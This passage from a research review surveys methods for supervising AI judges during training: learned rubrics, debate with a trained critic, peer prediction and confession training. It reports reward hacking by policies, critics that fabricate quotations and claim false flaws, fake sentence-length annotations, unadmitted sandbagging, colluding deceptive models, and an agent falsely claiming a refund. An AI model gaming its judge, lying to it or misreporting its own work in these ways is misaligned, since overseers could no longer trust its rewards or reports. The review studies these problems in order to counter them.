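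Sun and colleagues came within 0.3 points of the human criteria by learning from earlier preferences. A model compares preferred and rejected answers and proposes criteria that tell them apart. Training keeps the criteria most useful on difficult pairs, and a small network then selects six for each new prompt. The target is still human preference, so the criteria could favor confident answers if the people choosing did. They did not train a policy against these criteria, so we don't know whether one could learn to meet them without writing better answers.

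*Open Rubric System* (2026) fixes only general principles in advance and adapts the detailed criteria to the differences between the two answers. This can capture points nobody foresaw, but it also lets the answers influence the standard the judge uses to compare them.

Committing to notes about the answers doesn't have the same benefit. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 list the strengths and errors of two answers, then choose between them in a second call that showed only the list. Agreement with people was 4 to 6 points lower than when the models did both steps in one call, and the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers was 8 to 10 points higher. The notes left out details that the judge needed and could no longer look up. They were also based on the candidates' answers, so they gave the judge no independent standard.

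## Opposing models, peer comparison and rewarded confessions

A judge that is weaker than the policy often can't reach the right answer on its own, so it needs information from another source. A second model can look for mistakes in the answer, other models can answer the same question, or the policy itself can report what it did wrong. Any of these sources can mislead the judge, so the developer has to reward them for accuracy too, or at least make sure their false claims do little harm.

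### Training against an opponent

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two models argue before a judge, and the hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on an AI judge's verdicts.)

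In their protocol, the policy writes a solution to a mathematics problem. The same model then acts as a critic and critiques the solution. A judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the policy receives a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. Training improves the model in both roles but never changes the judge. After training, the developer keeps only the solution and drops the critic, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

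The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one run that trained on it directly.

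| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | accuracy stays near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | accuracy levels off |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the first and last rows, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. They give a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They did three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic.

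Without a critic, the policy learned to include commentary that imitated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy did not learn to add this commentary, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

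Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy hacked it faster. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the policy worked no better than no critic.

### The critic's own tricks

The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct. The standard prompt instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward outweighed the instruction.

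In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic still used bold type and capitals and wrote emphatically that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Its critiques were most aggressive at the 150-word limit, though accuracy remained stable.

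The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge, whose reasoning was turned off and whose replies were limited to fewer than fifty words. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these falsehoods. Letting the policy reply to the critique made the weaker judge's verdicts more reliable, and their accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a single critique.

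Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind the critic lying if the first answer improves. This is reasonable up to a point. A false attack lowers the reward for a right answer, but training still favours right answers as long as they survive attacks more often than wrong ones. In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues cite, accuracy rose even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. However, some real errors take more than the 150-word limit to explain.

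Critics can also help without any training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming and logic problems and weaker models judge the answers. They compared debate, in which a critic was free to agree or disagree with the answer, with a version in which the answering model defended its answer unopposed. Adding the critic improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. In those three pairs, the false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

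In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once a critic was present, the judge checked the answer much less often and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a more capable critic and a judge that checks the critic's claims, though they note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds mathematics problems, they describe the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

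Rebuttals made no measurable difference in their tests, unlike in Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge. One possible reason is that an untrained critic has not yet learned to make confident but unfounded objections, so the policy has less to rebut.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried a more elaborate form of debate without success. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, a second gives each a probability of being true, and the first picks one to examine further. In theory, honest play gets the highest reward. In training, however, the models exploited the second model's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou used models with 1 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones. But they point out that proving that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach it, which matters for every method in this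 section.

### A judge facing an expert and an impostor

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) prove a result of this kind for a judge that chooses between two speakers. Their main application is preference training in which a person compares answers from two chatbots, only one of which has access to the facts.

Suppose the truth is a number from −100 to 100, with every value equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows the number, while the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. The judge has an estimate that is within 50 of the truth. The speakers each name a number at the same time, and the judge must then choose one speaker. The judge wants to choose the expert, and each speaker wants to be chosen.

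If the expert is truthful and only one of the numbers lies within 50 of the judge's estimate, that number must be the expert's. If both do, the judge cannot tell who the expert is. Suppose the judge then tosses a coin. The quack does best by naming a moderate number, because 0 passes the judge's check 50% of the time and 100 only 25%. Hörner and Onuchic compare this to sycophancy, since the quack says what the judge already finds plausible.

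The judge can remove this advantage by favouring the more extreme of two plausible numbers. In the paper's equilibrium, a quack who names 100 wins 83% of the time if the number passes the check, and a quack who names 0 wins 42% of the time if it passes. Because 100 passes less often than 0, each number wins about 21% of the time overall. The quack has no reason to prefer moderate numbers and picks at random from the whole range. The expert can do no better than tell the truth.

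The theorem shows that this truthful equilibrium exists and that no other equilibrium lets the judge find the expert more often. In the example, the judge chooses correctly 79% of the time. The theorem doesn't show that the speakers will end up in this equilibrium. In another equilibrium of the same game, both speakers name numbers unrelated to the truth and the judge chooses at random. Even in the best equilibrium, the quack always bluffs.

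The result also requires that exactly one speaker is the expert and that the judge can't refuse to choose. A second theorem covers two partly informed speakers, but the less informed one must know only a blurred version of what the other knows. The proof doesn't work if the speakers have independent evidence.

Hörner and Onuchic also prove that a more elaborate debate could not help this judge. In their model, a speaker can only make claims, which the judge compares with a fixed estimate. A critic that points to a faulty line in a solution gives the judge something new to check, so the proof doesn't contradict the results from Google DeepMind.

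### Paying a report for what it predicts

Peer prediction rewards a reporter when their report helps predict someone else's, so it doesn't need an answer key. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed it for settings such as product reviews.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%, so the average is 65%. A dissatisfied buyer should suspect that the product is poor but still expect 54% of other buyers to be satisfied. If the website paid her for agreeing with another buyer, she would do best to claim falsely that she was satisfied.

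Peer prediction instead turns her report into a forecast. If she reports that she is satisfied, the website forecasts a 71% chance that another buyer will report the same. If she reports that she is dissatisfied, it forecasts 54%. It then pays her according to a proper scoring rule, here the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. For a dissatisfied buyer, the average scores are

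honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

A satisfied buyer also does better by being honest, with an average of −0.60 compared with −0.66. (The scores are negative, but the website can add a constant to all of them.)

This works only if the other buyer is honest. The buyer and the website must also agree on how common good products are and how often each kind satisfies people, or the forecast won't match her own beliefs. Her experience must also carry some information about the other buyer's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an attempt to elicit honest grades that failed this last condition. It scored each grader against a quantity independent of what the grader had observed, so a grader could give the same grade every time without scoring worse.

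### A very small model as the scorer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper presented at ICLR, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A further model, which they call the expert even though it may know very little, estimates how likely one model's answer (the target) is with and without seeing another's (the source). The source earns

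score = log P(target | source) − log P(target)

and the calculation runs over all pairs of answers. An answer scores well if it makes the other answers easier to predict.

In the main training experiment, four copies of Llama 3.1-8B answered questions from a set of about 37,000, and one had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, with 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than choosing the pairs with an LLM judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

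They take this as evidence that peer prediction withstands optimization, but the experiment is a mild test. The training pairs were fixed in advance, so the policy couldn't search for answers that exploit the expert, as a policy does in reinforcement learning. Also, three of the four copies that wrote the answers were honest.

In a second experiment, models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

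| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| LLM judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The LLM judge improved with size, while peer prediction worked best with a small expert. With the largest expert, peer prediction scored wrong answers higher than right ones on average. Qiu and colleagues explain that a small expert can't answer the question and has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one hurts it. A larger expert needs less help. But the pattern is not consistent, because when they compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert scored the honest copy higher on 66–81% of questions, about the same as a 0.5-billion-parameter one (67–80%).

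The method's performance also varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so the method would have misled a developer in that last subject.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium when all the models start from the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives the answering models a higher reward. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately optimal with enough models. But even a loose guarantee requires about 70 answering models and 70 experts for a question with four options, and tens of thousands of each for free text of up to 1,024 characters. The guarantee therefore has little bearing on an experiment with four answering models and one expert.

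### Coordinated false reports

If all the buyers in the product example claim to be satisfied, whatever their experience, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. A single buyer who honestly reported dissatisfaction would score ln 0.54, or −0.62, so nobody has a reason to stop lying. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that truth-telling is one of many equilibria, and that uninformative ones can score at least as high.

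Qiu and colleagues' score removes this advantage only if the expert's predictions account for the coordination. If the expert already predicts with certainty that every report will say "satisfied", the source can't improve its predictions, so the score is zero. If its predictions still assume honest reports, each coordinated report scores ln(0.71 / 0.65), or about 0.09, while honest reports average only 0.015.

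Their proofs do not cover collusion, and their experiments with groups of four models gave mixed results. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the result varied when three of the four models were deceptive. The deceptive models were prompted to deceive, and policies trained together on the scores might learn to coordinate more effectively.

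Models can also give the same false answer without coordinating, as panels of judges do. A shared error can make other models' answers as easy to predict as a shared truth does.

### Rewarding a confession

In OpenAI's confession method, the policy reports on its own answer. Manas Joglekar and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it and adds further results.

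After the policy answers, a new prompt asks it for a report. The report lists the objectives a good answer should have met, explains whether the answer met each one, and names any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A policy that cheated can therefore admit it and keep the reward it got by cheating. Barak and colleagues compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the policy can turn itself in.

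A judge also scores the confession, and the policy could fool that judge too. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. If a policy has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge of the answer, cheating has the higher expected reward. But once the policy has cheated, an honest confession is easy, because it only has to show how it cheated. The judge can also check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

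If the judge credits a true admission of failure with probability *a* and a false denial with probability *b*, a policy that has detected its own failure earns more by admitting it whenever *a* is greater than *b*. A judge that credits 80% of false denials still rewards honesty if it credits 95% of true admissions. The judge must also credit a true claim of success more often than a false admission, or the policy will learn to admit failure even when it has succeeded.

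OpenAI tested the method with a deliberately weak judge. The policy had to write texts whose sentences had specified lengths, for example alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the policy learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their true length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same weak model judged the confessions, yet these became more accurate, reaching nearly 100% when the policy had failed. Accuracy was also high when the policy had followed the instructions, so the policy had not learned to confess every time.

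Barak and colleagues also tested a newer training run on several kinds of bad behaviour absent from its training data. When the behaviour had occurred, trained policies were more likely to name it as the reason for a failed objective. An apparent exception was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In this test, a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. In most of the missed cases, the policy admitted to giving wrong answers but not to doing so to keep its score from exceeding 50%.

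Confessions were more often wrong when the policy had failed through confusion than when it had misbehaved deliberately, so the method helps less with confident errors that the policy does not detect. The fixed format can also miss problems that its designers did not anticipate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same weights that produce the answer, so it could in theory make the answers worse. The paper proposes instead training an honest persona in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

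### What each method needs

All three methods take more compute than a single verdict. Debate trained more slowly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and only half of each batch trained the solutions. Qiu and colleagues estimate that peer comparison takes 20–80 GPU-hours to score two 8-billion-parameter models on their questions, while an LLM judge takes 10–30 to assess one. A confession adds a second output and a second verdict to each answer, but it needs no answer key, so OpenAI can add it to ordinary training tasks.

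The methods also suit different errors. For example, the airline agent falsely claimed to have refunded $686. If the agent can detect that it never issued the refund, a confession is the most direct remedy, and a judge can check it against the log. A critic could also point out the missing refund, but it would have to find the error itself, and the judge would have to check the log rather than trust the more confident side. Peer prediction can't help unless other models have independently inspected the same account.

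A policy that has learned a wrong date and reports it sincerely has nothing to confess. A critic can help if it has learned the right date and can point to something the judge can check. Other models can help if they have learned the right date and report it independently. If every model involved has learned the same wrong date, none of the three methods will expose the error.
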